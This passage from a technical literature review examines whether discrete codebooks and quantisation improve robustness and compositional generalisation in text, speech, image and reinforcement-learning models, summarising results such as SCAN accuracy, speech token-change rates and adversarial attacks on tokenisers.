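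*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for transformers. The task is a graph of sums, differences and products modulo 23, in which each value depends on earlier ones. Small transformers are trained on graphs of up to 32 values and tested on graphs of up to 128, which they must solve without mistakes. A transformer that writes out its steps as text can handle about 40 values, but its accuracy drops quickly on larger graphs.

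A transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and learns from the correct intermediate values does better, but slowly gets worse as the webs grow. Converting its state to discrete symbols after each round improves it significantly, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to noise accumulating without the conversion. The conversion cannot correct a step that produces the wrong symbol, so they also corrupt some values during training to teach the model to repair mistakes. The model is then close to perfect at every size they tested.

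Altabaa and colleagues specify in advance that each symbol consists of a token type, a variable, an operation and a value, so their model does not learn a codebook in the usual sense either. Liu and colleagues hoped training would discover these separate heads.

### New combinations of objects and their properties

Most recent work on new combinations in images relies instead on object-centred models, which divide their representation into slots, one for each object. The contents of a slot can be continuous. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that such models can handle new combinations of an object's properties. Models that aim to give each property its own coordinate, without separating the objects, had shown very little of this ability.

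*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using questions about images from three simulated worlds that show combinations of properties absent from training. Object-centred encoders do better in the harder settings and need fewer images. Ordinary encoders do better only in the easier settings, and typically with substantially more computation in the layers that answer the questions. The comparison controls for representation size, which most codebook experiments do not, but it tests whether slots help rather than whether discreteness does.

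World models, which predict how a scene will change, are the closest modern counterparts to the grid-world experiment. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that object-centred versions support new arrangements of objects, but that the computation needed to model every pair grows with the square of the number of objects. According to *Relational Structural Causal Models*, researchers have done relatively little testing of these models on unseen combinations of objects. A natural next step from the work of Liu and colleagues would be to put a shared codebook between the slots of an object-centred world model and test it on scenes with more objects than those in its training data.

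Research on agents that invent their own language has produced mixed results. Many researchers assume that a narrow discrete channel encourages agents to build messages from reusable pieces. *CtD* (2026) supports this assumption with agents that develop a compositional language using a learned codebook.

*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) found the opposite. In its experiments, one pretrained vision network sends a message that another uses to identify a target image. This resembles swapping parts that share a language, since the networks differ and new ones can be added later. Discrete messages were much less accurate than continuous ones and showed no sign of generalising better. Trying other settings did not change this. The paper suggests that training is the obstacle, because the error gradient cannot pass through the discrete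 channel. A codebook trained with a straight-through estimator might do better, since the estimator passes an approximate gradient.

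## What has been found for text?

Language researchers routinely withhold particular combinations of familiar things from training and then test models on them, which none of the tests of discrete messages did. In one such language test, a codebook together with a matching change to attention raises accuracy from 40% to 99%. The rest of the evidence for text is much thinner. A method with quantised prompts makes small gains on unfamiliar domains, and most other work on codebooks in language models measures something other than robustness. The gains Mao and colleagues found on sketches and stylised images have no close equivalent in text.

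### Why text is different

An image enters a model as thousands of numbers that can each change slightly, whereas text enters as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector for each token in a table that is already much like a codebook, except that nothing has to be rounded. A misspelling replaces a word's token with others rather than moving the word a short distance within its cell. A codebook can therefore act only on what comes after the tokens, such as word vectors, the features of an inner layer or a summary of the whole text.

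The shortcuts are different too. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to predict that the hypothesis is implied if it repeats the premise's words, and contradicted if it contains "not". The first rule fails on "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share every word although neither implies the other.

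Rounding the word vectors doesn't remove this shortcut, because a repeated word gets the same codeword both times. If "lawyer" and "judge" fall in the same cell, the two sentences become identical. The model can also still use negation as a shortcut if "not" has its own codeword. If "not" shares a codeword with other words, the model may be unable to tell a statement from its denial. A codebook deeper in the network, where the model has already combined the words, could in principle keep the meaning and drop the overlap. But training would have to favour the meaning over the overlap, just as it would have to favour the cow over the grass.

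### New combinations of words

SCAN is a set of simple commands that a model translates into actions, so "walk twice" becomes two walking actions. In one of its tests, the model sees "jump" only on its own during training, along with phrases such as "walk twice" and "walk around left", and must then translate new phrases such as "jump twice". An ordinary transformer gets 3.7% of the new phrases right.

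Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2024), in *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings*, trace the failure to attention. The transformer distributes its attention differently over "walk around left" and "jump around left", although the two have the same structure. Their model uses a small codebook to group words by their role in a sentence, and training the codebook maximises

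H(Z) − H(q(z | x), p(z | ẑ))

Here z is the codeword of a word x, and ẑ denotes the codewords of the surrounding words. The first term is largest when the model uses all codewords equally often, which also discourages codebook collapse. The second term is small when the surrounding codewords predict z. Predicting from codewords instead of words matters because "police" and "professor" rarely have the same neighbours, but both tend to appear after an article and before a verb.

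Attention uses queries and keys to compute how much each position takes from the others, and values for the content it passes on. In the strict version of the model, the queries and keys come from the codewords and the values from the original words. If "walk" and "jump" share a codeword, replacing one with the other changes the content but not the attention weights. A softer version keeps ordinary attention but penalises the squared distance between its output and the output computed from codewords.

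The table gives the results, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper reports them. COGS tests conversion of English sentences into logical forms, and CoGnition tests English-to-Chinese translation of new phrases. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better.

| Test | Measure | Transformer | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in new phrases | Accuracy (%) | 40.0 (17.3) | 99.4 (1.0) |
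| SCAN, "around right" | Accuracy (%) | 69.5 (9.2) | 99.6 (0.6) |
| COGS | Accuracy (%) | 82.6 (0.5) | 83.4 (0.7) |
| CoGnition | BLEU | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| CoGnition | Test sentences with the new phrase mistranslated (%) | 29.6 | 18.1 |

(The "jump" test here uses a training set with twice as many action words as the original, which is why the ordinary transformer scores 40% and not 3.7%.)

This result is the clearest support so far for the idea that shared symbols help with new combinations. Noise absorption cannot explain it, because each word's vector and codeword are fixed after training, so "jump" has the same codeword in a new sentence.

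The codebook alone does not produce the gain, though. Jiang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the model, using strict attention on SCAN and soft attention on CoGnition:

| Version | SCAN, "jump" (accuracy, %) | CoGnition (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.4 (1.0) | 62.4 (0.5) |
| Standard VQ instead of grouping by role | 78.4 (34.0) | 60.9 (0.1) |
| Grouping by role, but ordinary attention | 53.8 (18.4) | 61.1 (0.3) |

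The 34-point spread with standard VQ suggests that some runs found useful groups and others did not. With ordinary attention, the codebook improves on the plain transformer by less than the variation between runs. The gain therefore depends on what the codewords group together and where the model uses them.

The result also depends on codebook size. With 6 codewords, "jump" shares a codeword with the other verbs, but with 12 it gets its own. The model also needs evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", and the only evidence in the training data is that both occur as complete commands. Accuracy is below 5% when each such command appears once or ten times in training, 79.4% with 100 repetitions, and 100% with 1,000.

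Strict attention suits artificial languages better than natural ones. On CoGnition it scores 59.9 BLEU, slightly below the plain transformer. Jiang and colleagues explain why with the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. "Big" and "small" probably share a codeword, so strict attention treats both sentences alike and cannot use the difference to work out what "it" refers to. Soft attention avoids this problem but scores only 47.4% on the SCAN test.

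More varied training data can make the codebook unnecessary. When the SCAN training set had 84 action words instead of 4, an ordinary transformer reached 100% accuracy. The paper also cites earlier studies showing that large pretrained models can generalise to new combinations, so the codebook is mainly useful where training data are limited.

The soft version also improves ordinary translation between English and German or French, by 0.7 to 1.4 BLEU. Those tests have no significant distribution shift, so part of its benefit on CoGnition may be better translation in general.

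### Codebooks inside language models

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) added codebooks to the layers of pretrained language models and then fine-tuned the models. The quantiser picks the k codewords most similar in direction to a feature and passes on their sum. With k = 8, the bottleneck lets through more information than a single codeword would, but still far less than a continuous feature.

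The table shows how well the models predict the next token in Wikipedia articles. The codebooks are on the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5 |
| 410 million parameters, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4 |
| 410 million parameters, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8 |

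The tighter bottleneck lowers performance about as much as shrinking the model from 410 to 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues accept this drop because they want features that people can understand and control. Many of their codewords have a recognisable meaning. For example, forcing the codewords associated with football to be active raises the share of generated texts that mention football from 7.5% to 95%. They do not test accuracy under distribution shift.

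The same technique could test for shortcuts. A researcher could find the codewords that respond to negation in an NLI model, replace them, and check whether the model's answers still depend on the word "not". This could be difficult because codewords do not always respond to the obvious word. In a model trained on children's stories, a codeword for fighting was active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". If only the attention heads have codebooks, information can also reach later layers through the rest of the network.

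The closest match to the argument about domain gaps is a translation model. In *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2022) quantise the encoder's output so that sentences with the same meaning in different languages are more likely to share codewords. They hope this will make the model more robust in unseen conditions. They report that it is competitive with two strong alternatives in zero-shot tests, where the model translates between languages that were never paired in training. A codebook is therefore a workable option for zero-shot translation, but not clearly better than the alternatives.

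Other work has different aims. *Discrete Latent Variable Representations for Low-Resource Text Classification* (2020) uses VQ-VAE features to classify texts when few labels are available. *Token Assorted* (2025) shortens the reasoning that a language model generates before it answers by replacing the first part with codewords from a table of 1,024, one for every 16 tokens. These codewords represent the model's own reasoning, so they do not filter its input.

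### Quantised prompts on unfamiliar domains

*Vector-Quantized Input-Contextualized Soft Prompts for Natural Language Understanding* (Bhardwaj, Saha and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct out-of-domain test. It builds on prompt tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and learns 100 vectors to place in front of every input. The paper's method, VIP, adapts these vectors to each input with a small encoder, quantises the results with a codebook of 1,000 codewords, and adds the quantised vectors to the original ones. To quantise each vector, VIP averages ten codewords sampled from those nearby. The language model is T5-base, with about 250 million parameters.

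In the NLI test, models are trained on ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, and tested on five others. All scores are percentages. CB uses the average of accuracy and F1, SNLI uses F1, and the rest use accuracy.

| Test set | Prompt tuning | VIP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 43.1 | 59.7 | 16.6 |
| SNLI | 62.6 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| AXB | 63.8 | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| AXG | 49.9 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| RTE | 70.2 | 71.8 | 1.6 |

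The average gain is 5.3 points, but CB, a very small dataset, accounts for most of it. Without CB the average is 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 on ANLI itself.

For question answering, they train on each of six datasets in turn and test on six others. VIP does better in 23 of the 36 pairings, and its average F1 score is 0.6 points higher. On the datasets it was trained on, the average gain is slightly larger, at about 0.75 points. VIP therefore seems to be a somewhat better way to tune prompts for question answering, but there is no sign that it helps specifically with distribution shift.

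How much the codebook contributes to these out-of-domain results is unknown, because Bhardwaj and colleagues report scores for a version without quantisation only on familiar domains. The codebook clearly helps on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, where VIP averages 69.1, compared with 66.7 for adapted prompts without a codebook and 67.7 for ordinary prompt tuning. The unquantised prompts vary too much from input to input, which makes training unstable, and in several runs they collapsed to the same prompt for every input. VIP's advantage over prompt tuning could also come partly from training more parameters (about 0.9 million compared with 0.1 million), although longer ordinary prompts made performance worse.

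### Data that change during training

The discrete key-value bottleneck of Träuble and colleagues addresses a different problem, the tendency of a network to forget earlier classes as it learns new ones. This happens because each update changes weights that all classes use. The bottleneck prevents much of the forgetting by keeping the keys fixed and training only the values paired with them.

Suppose the keys are the three codewords from the running example, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A training example with the feature (0.6, 0.3) retrieves the value paired with (0, 0), and the update changes only that value. If a later class produces features near (2, 0), learning that class doesn't change the value paired with (0, 0). Forgetting can still occur when two classes share a cell, which is one reason the method uses many keys and several heads.

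Träuble and colleagues train their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time and without returning to earlier ones. Its final accuracy is 77.3%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method using the same pretrained encoder. With an encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, its accuracy is 91.3%.

*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Diera, Galke and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to BERT, a small pretrained language model. It compares twelve variants, which differ in how they divide the features into heads, when and how they combine the tokens of a text, and whether the final classifier has its own weights. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of messages on 20 topics, accuracy ranges from 11.0% to 77.8%. The best variant looks up values for every token and then averages them. Averaging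 before the lookup lowers its accuracy to 53.6%, probably because one vector cannot hold enough of the text. A linear classifier on a frozen BERT scores 72.1%, and a fully fine-tuned BERT scores 84.1%.

They then train on data that arrive in stages. In the domain-incremental test, the task is always to tell positive from negative reviews, but the type of product changes at each stage. In the class-incremental test, each stage adds two new newsgroups, and in the task-incremental test, each stage adds a different kind of language task. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all stages at the end of training. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier stages, and CTR adds special modules to the network. The key-value results are for the variant whose classifier has no weights.

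| Method | Domains | Classes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully trained | 88.50 | 53.95 | 62.12 |
| Frozen BERT, trained classifier | 87.42 | 96.35 | 71.90 |
| EWC | 86.21 | 96.80 | 66.54 |
| CTR | 88.73 | 95.53 | 72.71 |
| Key-value, keys from the current stage | 80.99 | 59.67 | 58.12 |
| Key-value, keys from Wikipedia | 82.12 | 96.30 | 68.79 |
| Key-value, keys from all stages | 83.93 | 97.06 | 69.65 |

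The bottleneck scores highest in the class-incremental test, but only if its keys come from data that cover more than the current stage. Even then, it beats a frozen BERT by just 0.7 points. In the class and task columns, the model is given each test example's stage, which makes forgetting much easier to avoid.

Without that information, the bottleneck has a much larger advantage. On news articles whose eight classes arrive one at a time, it reaches 81.2% accuracy (81.9% in the paper's appendix). DER++, which stores old examples and trains on them again, reaches 16.7%, and a frozen BERT with a trained classifier reaches 3.4%. With 52 classes, the figures are 47.8%, 35.8% and 3.4%, respectively.

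The domain-incremental test is the closest of these to a distribution shift, and the bottleneck does worse on it than every method without one. Diera and colleagues suggest that storing knowledge separately prevents it from carrying over between domains. If reviews of cameras and books retrieve different values, learning that "disappointing" is negative in camera reviews does little to help the model classify book reviews.

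These experiments measure forgetting during training, but they don't test robustness to unfamiliar domains, because all the test examples come from domains and classes that the model has trained on. An unfamiliar domain could cause a new failure, because its features may be nearest to keys that no training example selected. The values paired with those keys would still be close to their random starting points. One could check for this by counting how often inputs from a new domain select keys whose values never changed in training.

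### A bottleneck made of noise

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, limit information without a codebook. Their model turns BERT's summary of the input into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a smaller vector z. In training, the classifier receives a random sample from that distribution, and the loss is

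prediction loss + β × KL[p(z | x) ‖ r(z)]

Here p(z | x) is the distribution of z for input x, r(z) is a reference distribution that does not depend on the input, and β controls the strength of the compression. Keeping information about x makes the two distributions differ, so the model benefits only if that information improves its predictions enough. At test time, the classifier receives the mean of p(z | x), without noise.

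They trained the model on 6,000 examples from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, and tested it on 15 datasets. It did better than ordinary BERT on 13 of them, with an average gain of 5.51 points. The largest gains were 15.5 points on SPR and 12.5 on SciTail. Weight decay towards the pretrained weights, a common way to limit overfitting, gained only 0.99 points on average. When the training examples came from MNLI, a more varied NLI dataset, the bottleneck again helped on 13 datasets, with an average gain of 3.83 points.

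These are larger and more consistent improvements than any codebook has shown on text from unfamiliar domains, but the test is generous in some ways:

- Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings for each test dataset using labelled examples from that dataset, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have.
- The 15 datasets are not independent. Six of them are versions or subsets of SNLI and MNLI.
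- The training sets were small. On familiar data, the benefit generally shrank as they grew, from 2.7 points with 200 SNLI examples to 0.4 with 6,000.

One of the 15 test sets is SNLI itself, where the gain is only 1.3 points. Excluding it raises the average gain to 5.8 points.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested for shortcuts directly. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone often gives away the answer, so a classifier can beat chance without seeing the premise. They froze each trained encoder and trained a new classifier on its representation of the hypothesis. On held-out SNLI examples, this classifier reached 53.7% accuracy with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with the bottleneck, where chance is about 33%. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the new classifier for the bottleneck was trained on noisy samples, while the model itself uses the noise-free mean at test time.

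The proposed explanation is that superficial clues are redundant. A model needs many of them to predict as well as it could from a few features that capture meaning, so compression removes the clues first. This may be true of SNLI, but not in general, because some superficial clues take little information to record, such as the word "not" in a sentence or the grass behind a cow in an image.

Nobody appears to have replaced the noise with a codebook in this experiment. That comparison would show whether discreteness helps beyond limiting capacity. It would also need a version with the same extra layers but no compression, because on RTE, a small NLI dataset, those layers alone provided 1.7 of the full method's 2.6-point gain on familiar data.

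### Tests that are still missing

HANS is the standard test of whether NLI models rely on word overlap. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only some pairs. No one seems to have published results for a model with a codebook on HANS, or on sentiment tests in which the model never trains on the target domain.

Progress on HANS has come from choosing the training examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) first trains a simple model, such as one that ignores word order. It then fine-tunes BERT a second time on the examples that the simple model failed to learn or later forgot. This raises BERT's average accuracy on HANS by about 8 points, to 70.5%, with a slight loss on ordinary data. The same number of random examples has almost no effect, so the gain comes from the counterexamples.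 A codebook could help find such examples in text, as CoBalT's does in images, by grouping sentence pairs with similar word overlap or negation.

Recent successes with discrete states do not fill this gap in the evidence. For example, the arithmetic problems used by Altabaa and colleagues contain no misleading clues of the kind found in NLI.

A direct test would train versions of the same BERT model on MNLI with continuous features, a noise bottleneck, or codebooks of several sizes, then compare them on HANS. The codebook's position would matter as much as its size. If it quantised BERT's joint summary of both sentences, the model might have compared their meanings before that point, or only counted the words they share.

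## When does quantisation amplify a shift instead of absorbing it?

Speech and images offer more direct evidence than text of how quantisation can fail. A tiny change near the edge of a cell can swap one codeword for another, so the output moves much further than the input did. Features from a new domain can lie far from every codeword, and the lookup maps them to misleading ones. A codebook can also discard detail that made no difference in training but matters for the new data. The first of these failures is the best documented. In existing speech systems, noise too mild to trouble a listener changes between a sixth and nearly three quarters of the tokens.

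### Many tokens, many chances to flip

In the three-codeword example, moving a feature from (0.99, 0.3) to (1.01, 0.3) moves the output from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which is 100 times as far. This factor has no upper limit, because a feature can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary.

Few features lie that close, but the amplification remains when averaged over all of them. In the earlier example of features spread evenly along a line, let the codewords be s apart and the shift be δ < s. The average squared movement of the output is then sδ, compared with δ² without a codebook. Quantisation therefore multiplies it by s/δ, which is largest for the smallest shifts.

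An input with many tokens also gives a disturbance many chances to cross a boundary. If each of T tokens flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one flips is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Tokens | Example | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | One second of speech at 25 tokens per second | 22% |
| 196 | An image of 224 × 224 pixels in 16 × 16 patches | 86% |
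| 750 | Thirty seconds of speech at 25 tokens per second | 99.9% |

To keep the chance for the image down to 5%, each token would need a flip rate of about 0.026%.

In practice, flips are correlated, because noise that affects one patch often affects its neighbours. Flips therefore tend to cluster in fewer images, and more images have none. The average number of flips per image, about two in this case, stays the same.

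### Speech tokens in mild noise

A speech tokeniser turns a recording into a sequence of codewords, which a language model can process much as it processes words. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing tokenisers on noisy recordings. They measured unit edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean recording's tokens into the noisy one's, as a percentage of the clean sequence's length. They used either synthetic noise or recorded everyday sounds, kept quiet enough not to affect how people perceive the speech.

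The table gives this token-change rate for some of the tokenisers, averaged over six kinds of noise. StableToken is the design Song and colleagues propose.

| Tokeniser | Codebooks | Tokens per second, per codebook | Token-change rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 500 clusters | 1 | 50 | 20.2 |
| R-Spin | 1 | 50 | 16.5 |
| S³ | 1 | 25 | 26.2 |
| CosyVoice2 | 1 | 25 | 38.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1 | 50 | 26.7 |
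| SpeechTokenizer | 8 | 50 | 62.1 |
| StableToken | 1 | 25 | 10.2 |

Song and colleagues attribute the amplification to the quantiser and the training loss. The quantiser turns a small disturbance near a boundary into a different token. Tokenisers such as S³ learn by transcribing speech, and the loss depends only on the final text, so training does not penalise changes in the tokens if the text is correct.

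SpeechTokenizer uses residual quantisation, and the rate at which noise changes its tokens rises with each added codebook. Each later codebook encodes a smaller remainder, so the same noise is larger relative to that remainder. If noise changes the token chosen from the first codebook, the remainder passed to all the later ones also changes.

CosyVoice2 uses finite scalar quantisation, which has no learned codebook to collapse, yet its tokens are less stable than those of S³ at the same number of tokens per second. Its vocabulary of 6,561 tokens is consistent with eight coordinates of three values each, and a token changes if any one coordinate crosses a boundary. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this may not fully explain the gap in stability.

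A low rate alone does not show that a tokeniser is robust, because a tokeniser with a single codeword would score 0%. A collapsed codebook would look stable for the same reason. StableToken's codebook has not collapsed, since it uses 99% of its 8,192 tokens on English speech.

Stable tokens are also associated with better speech recognition in noise. Song and colleagues trained the same language model on the output of four tokenisers. On clean speech the results were similar. On real recordings from CHiME-4, a test of speech in noisy places, the model got 35.9% of words wrong with StableToken and 51.1% with the next-best tokeniser. This comparison shows that unstable tokens are worse than stable ones, but none of the models reads continuous features, so it doesn't show that quantisation is worse than no quantisation.

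### How to make the tokens steadier

StableToken has five parallel quantisers, or branches. Each computes 13 numbers from the same feature and keeps only their signs, which gives 13 bits and 8,192 possible tokens. A majority vote across the branches decides each bit. If three branches each get a different bit wrong, all three have the wrong token, but the vote still produces the right one.

In training, two of the five branches receive a noisy version of the recording. A consensus loss pulls the numbers in all five branches towards their average, before the rounding. Song and colleagues removed these parts one after another. Averaged over the six kinds of noise, the token-change rates were:

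| Version | Token-change rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One branch | 25.4 |
| Five branches with voting | 22.5 |
| Five branches, noisy recordings in training | 18.4 |
| Five branches, noisy recordings and consensus loss | 10.2 |

Voting accounts for only 3 of the 15 points. Most of the improvement comes from training the continuous features to change less, so that fewer reach a boundary. Song and colleagues argue that penalising changes in the tokens themselves would make the gradients unstable.

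StableToken's training noise includes most of the kinds used in the test, as with the corrupted photographs of Yang and colleagues. But StableToken also holds up on ten categories of everyday sound that were absent from its training data, with a rate of 11.0% compared with 10.7% for familiar categories.

Training a tokeniser to ignore one kind of change can protect it against others. *DC-Spin* (2024) compares tokenisers with 500 units each:

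| Change to the recording | k-means clusters | Earlier tokeniser with a denoising objective | Spin | Best DC-Spin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50.6 | 36.5 | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Time stretch | 58.9 | 40.8 | 30.5 | 21.6 |
| Reverberation | 39.7 | 25.8 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Pitch shift | 36.5 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 24.1 |

Spin is trained only to ignore who is speaking, yet it is more stable in noise than the tokeniser trained to remove noise. It gains almost no robustness to pitch shift. *DC-Spin* suggests this is because the test's fixed shift makes high voices sound unnatural, while the voice changes in Spin's training are more natural.

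*Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) achieves roughly half the token-change rate of its baselines under the noise conditions used by Song and colleagues. *NormToken* (2026) names variation in the duration of sounds as another source of inconsistent tokens. It trains its tokeniser to reproduce tokens that a second model predicts from text, which contains no voice or background noise. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) instead explores enhancement at the recogniser's front end.

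### Attacks on image tokenisers

Random noise pushes features in all directions, but an attacker can look for the direction that leads across a boundary. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested such attacks on tokenisers that current multimodal models use. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Zero-shot UniTok and FuseLIP, which reads tokens from the TiTok tokeniser, classify pictures by matching them to text. The last row shows results for a language model that answers questions about pictures.

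| Model and test | No attack | Change of up to 2 | Change of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP, ten easy ImageNet classes | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| UniTok with a language model, average of three question sets | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

These results show that a codebook by itself provides essentially no protection against such attacks, but not that it makes matters worse, since continuous image encoders are also vulnerable.

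Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many of TiTok's 128 tokens per image changed under attack. At the larger attack size, about 125 changed even in images that FuseLIP still classified correctly. A changed token is therefore not always harmful, perhaps because many codewords have neighbours with nearly the same meaning. The same caution applies to the token-change rate in the speech results, which counts a swap between near-equivalent tokens as a full error.

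Their defence resembles StableToken's. They leave the codebook unchanged and fine-tune the encoder so that features of attacked images stay close to the original features of the clean ones. With mild fine-tuning, UniTok keeps 66.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and reaches 31.9% under the smaller attack. Stronger fine-tuning raises accuracy under that attack to 40.3% but lowers clean accuracy to 58.3%.

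### Robust, or only hard to attack?

Many attacks use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input to find the most harmful changes. A quantiser blocks this signal because its gradient is zero inside a cell. For the feature (0.95, 0.3) in the three-codeword example, the gradient is zero even though a move of just over 0.05 swaps the codeword. An attack that relies on this gradient will fail, and the model will look robust when it is not, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

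A fair adversarial test has to pass gradients through the quantiser. Bhagwatkar and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator, which is also what allows the model to be trained. Their robustness scores depend heavily on what the attack targets. After mild fine-tuning, UniTok scores 62.5% on ImageNet under the larger attack when only the tokeniser is targeted, but 10.5% when the whole classifier is. The fine-tuning used tokeniser-only attacks, so the higher score mostly reflects training against that kind of attack.

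This problem complicates the evidence for quantisation as a defence. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, protect agents that learn by trial and error. They quantise each number in the agent's raw observation separately, with a codebook of 4 to 16 values, and train the agent on the result. Their robustness score is the average reward over a range of attack sizes, rescaled so that higher is better. These are averages over five simulated control tasks:

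| Disturbance | No quantisation | Plain rounding | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.7 | 85.7 | 87.8 |
| Chosen to change the agent's action | 53.0 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| Chosen to lower the expected reward | 54.7 | 60.8 | 65.5 |

The codebook adds 11 points on average, but rounding to evenly spaced values already adds 6. Luu and colleagues see the quantiser's lack of a useful gradient as one of its advantages, because it makes the defence harder to get around. But the two deliberate attacks follow gradients, so the lack of one could account for part of the gain against them. It cannot explain the 6-point gain against random noise. Testing with an attack that bypasses the quantiser would show how much of the gain against deliberate attacks is genuine.

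Quantising raw observations should work better than quantising deep features. Suppose four evenly spaced codewords cover pixel values from 0 to 255. A change of up to 3 can then alter the assigned codeword only for values within 3 of a boundary, which are 18 of the 256, or 7%. In a tokeniser like TiTok, an encoder processes the pixels before quantisation and can amplify the same small change until nearly every feature crosses a boundary.

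The defence has limits. When the agents also train on attacked observations, the codebook's average advantage shrinks to about 3 points. Plain rounding can also work almost as well as a codebook. In the Atari game Freeway, a change of up to 3 cuts an unprotected agent's score from 33.9 to 0, but the agent scores 32.9 with a codebook and 32.7 with plain rounding. In Pong, the codebook fails too under a change of up to 10, and the agent scores −20.3, close to the worst possible score of −21.

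Luu and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the loss of reward by a constant times the largest distance, over all possible states, between a quantised clean observation and its quantised attacked version. For a state at the edge of a cell, this distance is the full gap between two codewords. If that gap is wider than the attack, the bound is looser with the codebook than without it. The defence helps because few states lie near an edge, but the bound depends only on the largest distance, so the theorem does not explain the gain.

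### Features far from every codeword

The lookup always returns a codeword, however poor the match. In the three-codeword example, the features (6, 1) and (2.1, 0) both map to (2, 0). Their squared distances from it are 17 and 0.01, but the later layers receive the same vector in both cases and process it as they would a familiar input. A standard quantiser does not pass on the distance, which would be a useful warning sign.

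Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, illustrate the geometry with a simulation that draws features from one disk and codewords from another of the same size. When the disks coincide, the average squared error is 0.05 and the features use every codeword, with a perplexity of 345. When the disks are far apart, the error is 1.19 and the features use only 2% of the codewords, with a perplexity of 3.8, so each lookup carries about 2 bits instead of more than 8. The simulation is about training, but codeword use could collapse in the same way when a well-trained codebook is applied to data from a new domain, and only on that data.

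They also test a real transfer by training VQ-VAEs with 16,384 codewords on ImageNet and using them to reconstruct face photographs from the FFHQ dataset. The table compares these models with ones trained on FFHQ. PSNR measures reconstruction accuracy in decibels, and higher is better. Wasserstein VQ, their own method, trains the codewords to match the mean and spread of the features. Online VQ repositions codewords by clustering.

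| Method | PSNR, trained on faces | PSNR, trained on ImageNet | Codewords used on faces after ImageNet training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ | 27.83 | 27.18 | 1.7 |
| Moving average | 28.39 | 27.69 | 12.5 |
| Online VQ | 27.68 | 27.91 | 33.2 |
| Wasserstein VQ | 29.03 | 28.62 | 99.2 |

Three of the four methods lose between 0.4 and 0.7 decibels, or roughly 10 to 20% more squared error. Online VQ does slightly better after training on ImageNet than after training on faces. The quantiser matters more than the training data here, since Wasserstein VQ trained on ImageNet beats the other three methods even when they are trained on faces. These results support the claim that Wasserstein VQ reconstructs images more accurately whichever dataset it is trained on. They give weaker support to Fang and colleagues' suggestion that matching the distributions may improve robustness to shift.

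Coverage failure is therefore mild in this test, but the test is also easy, because ImageNet photographs contain plenty of people and faces are not an unfamiliar domain. The test also transfers the whole model to the new data, not just the codebook, and has no version without quantisation for comparison, so it can't isolate the codebook's contribution to the loss.

The test also measures reconstruction rather than recognition, and a codebook could reproduce a face well but give a classifier tokens that it misclassifies. Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw a similar effect in FlexTok, another tokeniser. Their attacks fooled a classifier that used FlexTok's tokens, but the pictures rebuilt from those tokens remained clearly recognisable.

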